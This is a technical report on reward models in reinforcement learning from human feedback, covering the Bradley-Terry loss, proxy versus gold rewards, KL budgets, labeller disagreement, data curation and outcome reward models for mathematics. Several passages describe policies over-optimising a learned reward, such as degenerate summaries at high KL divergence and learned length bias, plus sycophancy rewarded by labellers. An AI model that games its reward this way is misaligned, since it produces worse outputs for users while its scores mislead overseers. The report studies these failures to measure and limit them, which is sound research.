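# Learned reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback: training, testing and the evidence needed to trust them

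## What a reward model is and what is claimed for it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a language model's output and returns a score, usually a single number. Developers train it on labelled examples, most often people's choices between two outputs to the same prompt. They then use its scores where people could not judge outputs fast enough, either to select the best of several answers or as the reward in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts and shifts towards those that earn more reward. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy, and the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

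*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) prints two machine-written summaries of a Reddit post by a twenty-year-old who wants tips for his first ever date, at the beach the next day. One mentions a date at the beach with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. The other adds that it is his first date, that they will cycle there and that he is nervous. A labeller reads both and picks one. A reward model scores each summary separately, together with the post, and might give 0.4 to the plainer summary and 1.3 to the fuller one (the numbers are invented). Only the difference between the scores matters, since adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, which most reward models use, a difference of 0.9 means a 71 per cent chance that a labeller would pick the fuller summary.

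### Origins and the three stages

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, and for many tasks nobody knows how to specify one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. People can recognise a good attempt, but the systems of the time needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to judge all of it would have been far too expensive. Christiano and colleagues therefore showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, from Atari games and simulated robots. They trained a network to predict which clip a person would choose and used that network to supply the reward. People judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

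Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with language models of up to 6.7 billion parameters. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended it to general requests and named the resulting models InstructGPT. The basic recipe has three stages, and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still introduces the subject with them:

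1. Instruction tuning. Labellers write good answers to prompts, and developers train a pretrained language model to imitate them. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts here.
2. Reward model training. Language models produce several answers to each prompt, labellers rank them, and developers train a reward model to predict the rankings. For InstructGPT the labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, on 33,000 prompts.
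3. Optimisation of the policy. The instruction-tuned model answers a further set of prompts, 31,000 for InstructGPT, for which nobody supplies labels. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty discourages the policy from moving far from the model that came out of instruction tuning.

Developers can repeat the last two stages, using new comparisons of the latest policy's answers. Ouyang and colleagues did this to some extent, but most of their comparisons came from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning. Their labellers still preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

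### Rewards without a reward model

In a video game, the program awards the points. *Reward Modeling*, by Lambert, describes the reward model as filling this role, except that developers build it from human preferences. Some language tasks don't need a reward model. For a mathematics problem with a known answer, a short program can compare the policy's answer with the key, and for code, unit tests can check whether it runs correctly. Such a rule-based verifier gives a reward without learning from labels. Lambert calls training on these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards and treats it as the newest branch of post-training, the work that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

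Anyone can inspect a fixed rule, but it can still be wrong, for instance when the unit tests cover too few cases. It is also of little use for scoring a summary or a letter of condolence, because neither has an answer key.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same human comparisons as a preference reward model, but trains the policy on them directly instead of training a separate network. It raises the probability of the preferred output in each pair relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The reward is implicit in the policy's probabilities. This removes a stage of training but does not solve the problem of an imperfect reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites earlier work in which policies without a separate reward model also improved at first and then got worse as optimisation continued.

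The case for a separate reward model is that developers can work on it by itself and test it before they train any policy. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth. The models correctly predicted 69.6 per cent of the new labellers' choices, compared with 72.4 per cent for the labellers they were trained on.

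A separate reward model also has more than one use. Ouyang and colleagues chose the final version of their instruction-tuned model by its reward scores. They also used the reward model's weights as the starting point for the value function, a network that estimates future reward during reinforcement learning. Developers can also replace a reward model and keep the labels it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues trained four successive generations, each on all the comparisons they had collected so far. The drawbacks are that a separate reward model adds another large network and has a fixed set of errors that the policy can learn to exploit.

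### Proxy, gold reward and distance

Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective". The proxy reward is the learned score that training raises. The gold reward is the standard that the proxy is meant to track, such as the considered preferences of the people who will use the system. Aouad and colleagues define the gold reward as a quantity that nobody observes. Developers see only samples of it, as labels from particular people. Ouyang and colleagues state that InstructGPT reflects the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their own labellers and researchers, rather than any broader notion of human values.

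Human labels are expensive, so many experiments use a large reward model in place of people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard. They labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs with it and trained smaller proxy models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. Because the gold model could score any output at little cost, they could track both rewards as they optimised a policy against the proxy. The gold reward rose at first, then fell while the proxy reward kept rising, a stage known as over-optimisation. This design allows precise measurement of how far the proxy departs from the gold model, but it does not reveal the gold model's own errors relative to people.

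Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from its starting point. It is the average, over outputs that the new policy produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. A KL budget is an upper limit on the divergence. In the work of Stiennon and colleagues, drawing eight summaries from the starting model and keeping the one with the highest score (best-of-N) gave a divergence of 1.2, and keeping the best of 512 gave 5.2. The final policy with 6.7 billion parameters, after reinforcement learning, had a divergence of 14.0.

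These figures do not measure optimisation on the same scale for every method. Stiennon and colleagues found that best-of-N and reinforcement learning gave summaries of similar quality at the same average reward, although reinforcement learning had moved the policy much further. Gao and colleagues explain that this can happen because a policy can drift in ways that don't affect the reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal. A report of a KL budget should therefore also state the optimisation method.

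Held-out data are labelled examples that developers keep out of training, so that a model cannot succeed on them by memorising. New comparisons from familiar labellers make an easier test than comparisons from new labellers, as the drop from 72.4 to 69.6 per cent indicates. On-policy outputs are sampled from the policy under training. They change as training proceeds, while the reward model usually stays the same. Stiennon and colleagues say their KL penalty is meant to keep the policy's summaries from becoming too different from those the reward model was trained on, and to keep the policy from settling on a single way of writing.

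### Four claims about a learned reward

The claim that a reward model works can mean several things, listed below from weakest to strongest. The ordering is this report's own, not a standard one.

- (A) The model predicts held-out labels. On comparisons outside its training data, it usually gives the higher score to the output that the labeller chose.
- (B) It ranks the outputs of a given policy correctly. Both outputs in each pair now come from that one policy.
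- (C) Optimising against it improves that policy up to a stated KL budget. The improvement has to show in people's judgements or another gold reward, since the proxy reward will rise in any case.
- (D) Its score can replace human judgement as a measure of the finished policy.

These claims are ordered by how much they demand in practice, but a later claim does not logically require the earlier ones. For example, a policy can improve under a reward model that misranks many pairs, as long as the errors do not all push in the same direction. The summarisation experiments of Stiennon and colleagues show how each claim can hold while the next fails.

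#### Prediction without correct ranking

The final summarisation reward models were trained on comparisons of summaries from people, several instruction-tuned models, best-of-N selection and policies trained with reinforcement learning. When one source is clearly better than another, a model can predict many labels just by recognising the source. Stiennon and colleagues removed this confound in a separate test by having one policy write both summaries in each pair. Their larger reward model matched labellers' choices in 69.7 per cent of pairs from the instruction-tuned policy, but only 62.3 per cent of pairs from the policy trained with reinforcement learning.

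That drop may not be a failure of claim B, because the labellers' agreement with one another also fell, from 70.8 to 60.4 per cent (the second figure has a standard error of almost 6 points). The later policy's summaries were probably harder to tell apart, and the reward model did about as well as a second labeller in both cases. ROUGE, an older measure that counts overlapping words, is a clearer example of a ranking that does not hold for a later policy. It agreed with labellers on 56.9 per cent of pairs from the instruction-tuned policy and on 49.9 per cent from the later one, which is no better than chance.

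Stiennon and colleagues used a hand-made test to expose a fault in the smaller reward model, which had 1.3 billion parameters. They took human-written summaries from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and added "What should I do?" to the end of each. This makes the summaries worse, because the posters are not asking for advice. The smaller model scored the unaltered summary higher only 34.3 per cent of the time, compared with 74.5 per cent for the larger model. On ordinary pairs from the larger instruction-tuned policy, a model of the smaller size had matched labellers' choices in 67.5 per cent of cases. It would misrank many pairs from a policy that sometimes adds such a question, and its average accuracy on other summaries would not reveal the problem.

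#### Correct ranking without safe optimisation

Using an earlier reward model, Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies under weaker and weaker KL penalties and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation produced better summaries, which would have been unlikely if the scores had mostly misranked the starting model's outputs, so claim B is plausible for the starting policy. Under stronger optimisation, labellers preferred the policies' summaries less often than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

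At a KL divergence of about 250, the summary of a man's post about wanting to learn gymnastics read "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Summaries of different posts had the same misspellings and ended in similar pleas for help. The same reward model thus supports claim C at a small budget but not at a large one, so the claim has to include the budget. Aouad and colleagues argue that the useful budget also depends on the amount of preference data, and grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

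#### Improvement without a trustworthy measure

The final summarisation policies meet claim C at the divergence they reached. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for summaries from an instruction-tuned model ten times its size. This result does not show that the researchers could have used the reward score to judge how good these policies were.

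One reason is selection, which Gao and colleagues illustrate with a simple case in which the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise. If the gold reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance, choosing outputs with a higher proxy reward always raises the expected gold reward, however strongly they are optimised. But each point gained on the proxy brings only half a point of gold reward on average, because the other half comes from choosing outputs whose noise happened to be high. A developer who reported the proxy reward would therefore overstate the gain by a factor of two. The results were worse in Gao and colleagues' own experiments, where the gold reward eventually fell.

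The other reason is that a policy can share its reward model's biases. Stiennon and colleagues found that their larger reward model favoured long summaries. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher 62.6 per cent of the time, whereas other people preferred it 76.4 per cent of the time. The policies learned to write longer summaries. After correcting for length, labellers preferred the larger policy's summaries to the human-written ones roughly 65 per cent of the time, about 5 points less than before. The reward score alone could not have separated better content from greater length.

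Both teams based their main results on human judgments, not on claim D. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Ouyang and colleagues used reward scores to choose between versions of a model, but they had people judge the finished InstructGPT models on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

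## Training a reward model on human comparisons

### From prompts to labelled pairs

Each training record for a preference reward model contains a prompt, the output a labeller chose and the output the labeller rejected. The chosen output need not be good. Lambert points out in *Preference Data* that a reward model can learn from a careful comparison even when every output to the prompt is wrong.

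Labellers often record how strongly they prefer one output to the other. A common scale has five points, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint for a tie. Its researchers then kept only which output won, so strong and slight preferences were recorded identically. Developers can also make pairs from separate ratings. For the UltraFeedback dataset, they took the highest-rated output for each prompt and paired it with a randomly chosen lower-rated one. Some pairs need no judge, such as a correct and an incorrect answer to the same mathematics problem.

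The outputs people compare should resemble those the reward model will later score. Language models write differently, so Lambert recommends that developers use outputs from the family of models they are about to train, although he concedes that the need for this is not well documented. Doing so also makes data collection slow and expensive, because people have to label new outputs for each version of the policy. He describes a small contract with a labelling company as costing around $500,000 and lasting six weeks, with much of the early data thrown away. Meta collected the comparisons for its Llama 2 model in 14 stages.

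### From a language model to a score

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and normally uses it to predict the next token. To turn the model into a reward model, developers attach a linear head, a small layer that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. They usually apply it at the last token, because only that token's hidden state depends on the whole prompt and output. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training models to reason, was built this way from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters.

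The scores now have to be linked to people's choices. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed a formula for this in 1952. Each item has a positive strength p, and a judge picks item 1 over item 2 with probability p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). An item with three times the strength of its rival wins three comparisons out of four. A network's score can be any number, positive or negative, so developers set p = exp(r), where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r₁) then gives:

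P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 0.5. Training searches for the network weights that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of all the choices together is a product over pairs. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the goal into a quantity to minimise. Each pair then contributes:

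loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes training a reward model on human comparisons as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

Suppose a reward model gives two outputs scores of 2.0 and 0.9. The difference is 1.1, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the first output with probability σ(1.1) = 0.75. If the labeller prefers the first, the loss is −log 0.75 = 0.29. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is −log 0.25 = 1.39. A model that scored both outputs equally would have a loss of −log 0.5 = 0.69 either way.

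The size of the correction also depends on the label. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is equal in size to the probability that the model gave to the choice the labeller did not make. If the model gave the first output a 0.75 probability of being preferred, the slope is 0.25 when the labeller prefers that output and 0.75 when the labeller prefers the other, so the unexpected label produces a correction three times as large. When a share p of labellers prefers the first output, the corrections in the two directions cancel and the average loss is lowest at a score difference of log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 1.1 when p is 0.75.

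### Why a single score has no absolute meaning

Adding 100 to both scores in the example leaves their difference at 1.1, so the loss and the corrections during training stay the same. The added constant can also differ between prompts, because each comparison uses outputs for the same prompt. A score of 2.0 for a summary and 0.9 for a poem is therefore no evidence that the summary is better. The training also doesn't justify a rule such as "accept every output that scores above 1". Best-of-N selection still works because it compares outputs for a single prompt.

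Multiplying the scores does change the predicted probability. Doubling them would raise the difference to 2.2 and the probability to 0.90. The loss thus determines how far apart the scores should be, but not their overall level. Checking whether a predicted 0.75 matches the share of people who agree requires a separate calibration test. Two reward models can also use very different ranges of scores. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) converted each model's scores into ranks before comparing the preferences of several reward models.

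### Variants of the loss

The basic loss ignores how strongly a labeller preferred the chosen output. For Llama 2, Meta's researchers subtracted a margin m from the score difference:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − m)

If a labeller rated two outputs 5 and 2, for instance, the margin could be 3. The difference of 1.1 in the earlier example would give a loss of 2.04 instead of 0.29, and the scores would have to be 4.1 apart for the loss to be 0.29 again. The margin uses more of the information in the labels, but with it σ(r₁ − r₂) is no longer the model's estimate of how often people choose the first output. Lambert reports that Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the improvement diminished with scale.

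Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, revived the idea for dialogues in which a language model plays a fictional character. They computed the margin from the reward model's next-token predictions, so that it widens as the chosen reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. They report a 13 per cent improvement in preference ranking over the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Their method also adds training pairs selected by an earlier version of the reward model, so the gain may not come from the margin alone, and role-play is a narrow test.

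The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine outputs per prompt, and each ranking implies a comparison for every possible pair, from 6 pairs for four outputs to 36 for nine. These pairs overlap heavily, and Ouyang and colleagues found that a reward model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs into the dataset as if they were independent. They instead put all the pairs from a prompt into one batch, the group of examples used for a single weight update, and averaged their losses so that a prompt with nine outputs counted no more than a prompt with four. Lambert describes this as typical practice.

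The Plackett-Luce model uses the ranking directly. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the labeller picks the best output, then the best of those that remain, and so on. With scores of 2.0, 0.9 and 0, the first output ranks first with probability 0.68, and the second then beats the third with probability 0.71. The probability of the whole ranking is 0.68 × 0.71, or 0.48. With only two outputs, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Starling's developers used a loss of this type, but it did not replace pairwise training.

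Overall, Lambert judges that no change to the loss has become a settled best practice. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared reward models built on Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, on several benchmarks. The original Skywork model had the highest average score, ahead of every variant with a modified loss. They caution that this result covers only one series of models. For their new reward models, they kept the plain Bradley-Terry loss and changed the data.

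### Noisy labels and biased labels

People often disagree about which of two outputs is better, as Stiennon and colleagues' labellers did. This disagreement limits how accurately any reward model can predict individual choices.

Random errors do limited damage to the ranking. Suppose that 75 per cent of people prefer the first output, but one label in ten is reversed. The first output then wins 70 per cent of the recorded comparisons, and the best-fitting score difference falls from 1.10 to 0.85. The scores move closer together but keep their order, and with enough data the errors average out. Large-scale reversals do more damage. Malik and colleagues flipped labels in a training mixture to produce bad reward models. Three of these scored 42.0, 21.9 and 6.1 per cent on a benchmark where random choice gives about 25. The lowest score is far below chance, as would be expected if the model had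 learned to score worse outputs higher.

Collecting more comparisons from the same labellers does not remove a systematic bias, because the new comparisons contain it too. If labellers choose the longer output more often than its content deserves, the reward model lowers its loss by giving longer outputs higher scores. Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model was biased towards long summaries in this way. Lambert lists further biases: a preference for certain formatting, undue weight on the opening words of an output, and sycophancy, where labellers reward an output for agreeing with or flattering them. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than sycophancy, which labelling instructions often fail to cover.

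Labels can also be sound but cover the wrong subject. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, trained a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters on 155,577 choices by visitors to Arena, a public website for comparing language models. They tested it on pairs of answers to mathematics, science and coding questions. They gave every training pair a weight, initially 1, and calculated how a small change in each weight would alter the trained model's loss on a separate set of 6,796 technical pairs. They then raised or lowered each weight to reduce that loss. Reweighting cut the loss on held-out technical pairs by 15 per cent, to 0.578.

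These figures imply a loss of about 0.68 for ordinary training, barely below the 0.69 that a model would get by giving every pair even odds. On this measure, the small model learned almost nothing about technical answers from the general public's choices until Driss and colleagues reweighted them. The method needs a trusted set of examples from the target subject, so it adapts a reward model to a known purpose rather than improving it in general.

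### Curating preference data

Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of open reward models mainly to their data. Of the twenty models that scored highest on RewardBench, an older benchmark, sixteen were derived directly or indirectly from the same base model or used very similar training data. To improve the data, they gathered 40 million preference pairs from public collections and kept 26 million.

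In the first of two stages, human annotators checked a small set of pairs under a detailed protocol. They could use search engines, run code and consult language models, but had to make the final judgement themselves. The researchers trained a reward model on pairs labelled by language models and tested it on the pairs that people had checked. They then looked up unlabelled pairs similar to each checked pair, adding more where the reward model had done badly. They added up to eight new pairs for a wrong prediction and two for a correct prediction made with a probability of 0.75. Several language models labelled the new pairs, using similar human-checked examples as guidance. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

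The second stage used no human labour. The best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked pairs screened tens of millions of further pairs. Where the reward model was already confident in a recorded label, the researchers kept the pair without checking it again. This makes the method affordable, but it probably lets through wrong labels that match the reward model's own errors.

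A new reward model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 75.2 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model in the comparison, which had 70 billion. An 8-billion-parameter version, also built on Qwen3, averaged 79.3. The new models start from newer language models than most of the models they were compared with, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of the data. Liu and colleagues report from separate experiments that both the amount of data and the quality of its curation contributed to performance.

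### Base model, data mixture and epochs

Malik and colleagues trained 120 Bradley-Terry reward models under controlled conditions and scored them on RewardBench 2, where a reward model usually has to pick the one correct output out of four. They drew training pairs from the Tulu mixture, which holds 270,000 comparisons judged by the language model GPT-4o, and the Skywork mixture, which holds 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. The results are therefore better evidence about learning from comparisons in general than about learning from human labels.

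The table gives the average score of the best reward model for each combination. SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning. "Tulu 8B DPO" and "Tulu 8B RL" are later stages of the same language model, after direct preference optimisation and after reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
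| Tulu 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |
| Llama 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Tulu 70B SFT | 66.2 | – | 72.2 |
| Llama 70B Instruct | – | – | 76.1 |

Combining the two mixtures raised the average score of every base model on which it was tried, by between 1.5 points (Tulu 8B SFT) and 8.8 points (Qwen) over the better single source. The better source varied by subject. With Tulu 8B SFT as the base, the Tulu data gave 74.3 on factual accuracy and 71.3 on recognising answers that stay on topic, while the Skywork data gave 62.9 and 93.7.

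The base model mattered about as much as the data. On the combined data, a reward model built on Llama 8B before instruction tuning scored 64.9, while one built on the instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. For Qwen 7B the scores were 68.2 and 73.3. Skills seem to carry over from the base model, since reward models built on Qwen 7B Instruct, which is strong at mathematics, beat the 70-billion-parameter reward models in that subject. Reward models may also favour outputs from their own base model or its close relatives. On 977 prompts, they tended to rank these outputs higher than other reward models did, a slight but statistically significant effect.

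An epoch is one pass through the training data. The usual advice is to stop after one, because a reward model can memorise its pairs. Malik and colleagues tested this advice at different learning rates, which set the size of each update to the weights:

| Base model, data and learning rate | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data, 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.2 | 60.1 | 60.0 |
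| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 60.0 | 63.5 | 61.9 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Tulu data, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 55.6 | 52.9 | 49.8 |
| Tulu 8B SFT, Skywork data, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 65.6 | 66.7 | 66.1 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct, Tulu data, 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 63.4 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

A second epoch added about 3 points in two of the five settings and lowered the score by almost 3 at the highest learning rate. The changes in the other two are too small to interpret, because two of Malik and colleagues' reward models with the same listed settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. A third epoch never improved on the second. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that its reward model, trained on human comparisons at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, did best after a single epoch. That model was about nine times larger and used other data, so the two findings can both be right. The number of epochs is worth testing together with the learning rate for each reward model.

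These scores are biased upward because the first table reports the best of several runs, chosen by their scores on the same benchmark. Differences of a point or less between its rows are weak evidence of a real difference.

### When labellers disagree systematically

The Bradley-Terry formula allows annotators to disagree, but only in a particular way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out the assumptions. Each annotator adds a personal bias to the true value of each output and always picks whichever then looks better. The differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, and are independent from one comparison to the next. Under these assumptions, the share of annotators who choose the first output is exactly σ(r₁ − r₂).

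Disagreement often reflects consistent differences between users. Suppose that 60 per cent of users always want short answers and 40 per cent always want detailed ones. The best-fitting score difference is log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. It would be the same if every user slightly preferred short answers and chose them 60 per cent of the time, so the score can't distinguish the two cases. A policy that maximises the score will write short answers for everyone, and 40 per cent of users will never get the detailed answers they want.

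With three outputs, a single score can fail to represent even the majority's preferences. Suppose three equal groups of labellers rank the outputs A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To match these shares, A's score would have to exceed B's by 0.69, B's would have to exceed C's by 0.69, and C's would have to exceed A's by 0.69, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three outputs the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that such cycles arise when different qualities decide different comparisons. It cites work that drops the single score and treats training as a game between two policies, each trained to produce the outputs that people prefer.

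Collecting more pairs does not solve the problem of hidden groups. The same review cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify the mix of annotator types, and that rankings of at least three outputs are necessary. If half of all labellers rank three outputs A-B-C and the other half C-B-A, every pair splits evenly, just as it would if all labellers ranked at random. Single choices from anonymous labellers could not distinguish these two populations, but full rankings would show that nobody in the first puts B at the top. Most developers split rankings into separate pairs for convenience, and this discards information about who disagrees with whom.

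A Bradley-Terry model's scores may not reflect even the disagreement that the model can express. In theory, pairs that divide annotators should end up with small score differences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) tested this on two datasets with several annotators per pair, measuring how often a disputed pair had a smaller score difference than an undisputed one. Guessing would give 0.5, and Bradley-Terry models reached only 0.44 to 0.49. Training on every annotator's label, instead of one combined label per pair, did not help. The models had still learned something about which output people liked, since they predicted preferences with an accuracy of 65 to 68 per cent.

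### Distributions and several scores

To represent disagreement among readers, a reward model can predict a distribution of scores for each output instead of a single score. *Diverging Preferences* proposes reward models that estimate a mean and a variance. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) has a language model assign a probability to each rating on a fixed scale. The probability that one output is preferred to another is then the chance that a rating drawn from the first output's distribution is higher than one drawn from the second's. If half of readers would rate an output 2 and half would rate it 9, its distribution can have a peak at each rating, whereas a single score would fall somewhere in between. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which all the distributions have the same single-peaked shape and differ only in position.

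The method can also use its fixed ratings to give scores an absolute level, which comparisons alone don't determine. Some training pairs carry labels of good, normal or bad, and an extra training step concentrates each output's probability in the matching part of the scale. This step changed average accuracy across four benchmarks by less than a point in either direction.

The evidence on accuracy is mixed. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2, compared with 68.6 for a 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model built on a different base. But the Bradley-Terry model scored higher on the benchmark of real human preferences, 68.3 to 63.9. Accuracy on pairs with one correct answer also doesn't measure whether the two peaks of a distribution correspond to two groups of people. The result of Qin and colleagues gives reason to doubt that they do if the training data are single pairs from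 anonymous labellers.

Multi-objective reward models predict a separate score for each attribute of an output, such as correctness, coherence or verbosity. They learn from ratings of these attributes by minimising the squared error. Good ratings are hard to collect because people take longer to rate several attributes than to choose the better output, and ratings by language models are often poor. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, therefore jointly trained a shared network with two linear heads. One head learns from chosen and rejected outputs with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other learns from attribute ratings.

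Zhang and colleagues tested the scores on prompts unlike those in the training data, using a larger reward model as the gold standard. When they trained the Bradley-Terry and attribute models separately and averaged their scores, best-of-N selection did worse than with the Bradley-Terry model alone, because the attribute model was weak. Joint training did better than either. After joint training, the Bradley-Terry head alone performed about as well as the average of both heads, which suggests that the attribute ratings had improved the shared network. In the same tests, a method that separates only length from quality did not prevent the gold reward from falling during reinforcement learning.

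Separate attribute scores let a developer see whether an output scored well for its accuracy or merely for its length, and change how much each counts. The developer still has to decide whose weighting to use. Combining the scores with one fixed set of weights again produces a single ranking, so the users who wanted detailed answers benefit only if the weights can vary from person to person.

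## Outcome reward models for judging whole answers

A preference reward model ranks answers to the same prompt, but its top-ranked answer can still be wrong. Developers train an outcome reward model (ORM) to predict whether an answer is correct. Each training record contains a problem, one complete solution and a label of 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, so solutions do not have to come in pairs.

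### Labels, loss and score

For problems with a known answer, a program can make the labels. A language model, called the generator, writes many solutions to each problem. The program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the answer key, and nobody reads the working. The training code then copies the label to every token of the solution. The tokens of the problem get no label and do not affect the loss.

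The network resembles a preference reward model, except that it produces a number w at every token of the solution and not only at the last. The logistic function turns each number into a probability that the solution is correct, pₜ = σ(wₜ). For a solution of T tokens with label r, Lambert gives the loss as a binary cross-entropy averaged over the tokens:

loss = −(1/T) Σₜ [r log pₜ + (1 − r) log(1 − pₜ)]

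Since r is either 1 or 0, one of the two terms is always zero. Suppose a solution has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the solution is correct, the loss is (0.69 + 0.36 + 0.11) / 3, or 0.39. If it is incorrect, the loss is (0.69 + 1.20 + 2.30) / 3, or 1.40.

At an early token, the network has to predict a solution's result from only its opening. If 30 out of 100 training solutions with the same opening reach the correct answer, the average loss at that point is lowest when the network predicts 0.3. Early predictions therefore estimate how often the generator succeeds from that point, and only the last prediction uses the whole solution. The loss also fixes the level of the scores, because adding a constant to every w would change the probabilities. An ORM can therefore give low scores to all the answers to a problem, which would be meaningless for a Bradley-Terry model.

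Developers still need one score per answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used the probability at the last token. Lambert also describes a simpler loss from *Exploring the Limit of Outcome Reward for Learning Mathematical Reasoning* (Lyu and colleagues, 2025). This loss averages the raw numbers over all tokens, turns the average into a probability and compares that with the label. The choice of method can change the score substantially. If the raw numbers at three tokens are −2, 0 and 5, the score is 0.99 using the last token, 0.73 averaging the raw numbers first, and 0.54 averaging the three probabilities.

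### The first ORM and its successors

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced the method in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* and called their model a verifier. They collected GSM8K, a dataset of 8,500 school mathematics problems that take two to eight steps to solve, and used 7,500 of them for training. They trained a generator on human-written solutions for only two epochs, because its solutions became too alike after that. The generator then generated 100 solutions to each training problem, about 750,000 in all, and they trained the verifier on these for one epoch. For each test problem, the generator produced another 100 solutions and the verifier selected the one with the highest score.

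With the full training set, a 6-billion-parameter generator paired with a verifier of the same size solved slightly more test problems than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model answering once. Cobbe and colleagues equate the gain to making the model about 30 times larger, but the comparison leaves out the computation needed to write and score 100 solutions per problem. With small training sets the verifier did not help, which they attribute to its memorising the correct answers before it could learn to recognise sound reasoning.

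A verifier that predicted only at the end of a solution learned faster at first than one that predicted at every token, but it soon overfitted and the token-level verifier overtook it. The loss was the squared error between prediction and label. Using cross-entropy instead, now the usual choice, made a negligible difference. Training the verifier to keep predicting the next token of each solution also improved its choices.

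Two other findings suggest limits to what the verifier had learned. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, so the verifier may have relied on fairly coarse cues. For the 6-billion-parameter models, performance rose with the number of solutions per problem up to 400, then fell as more were added. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search finds more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

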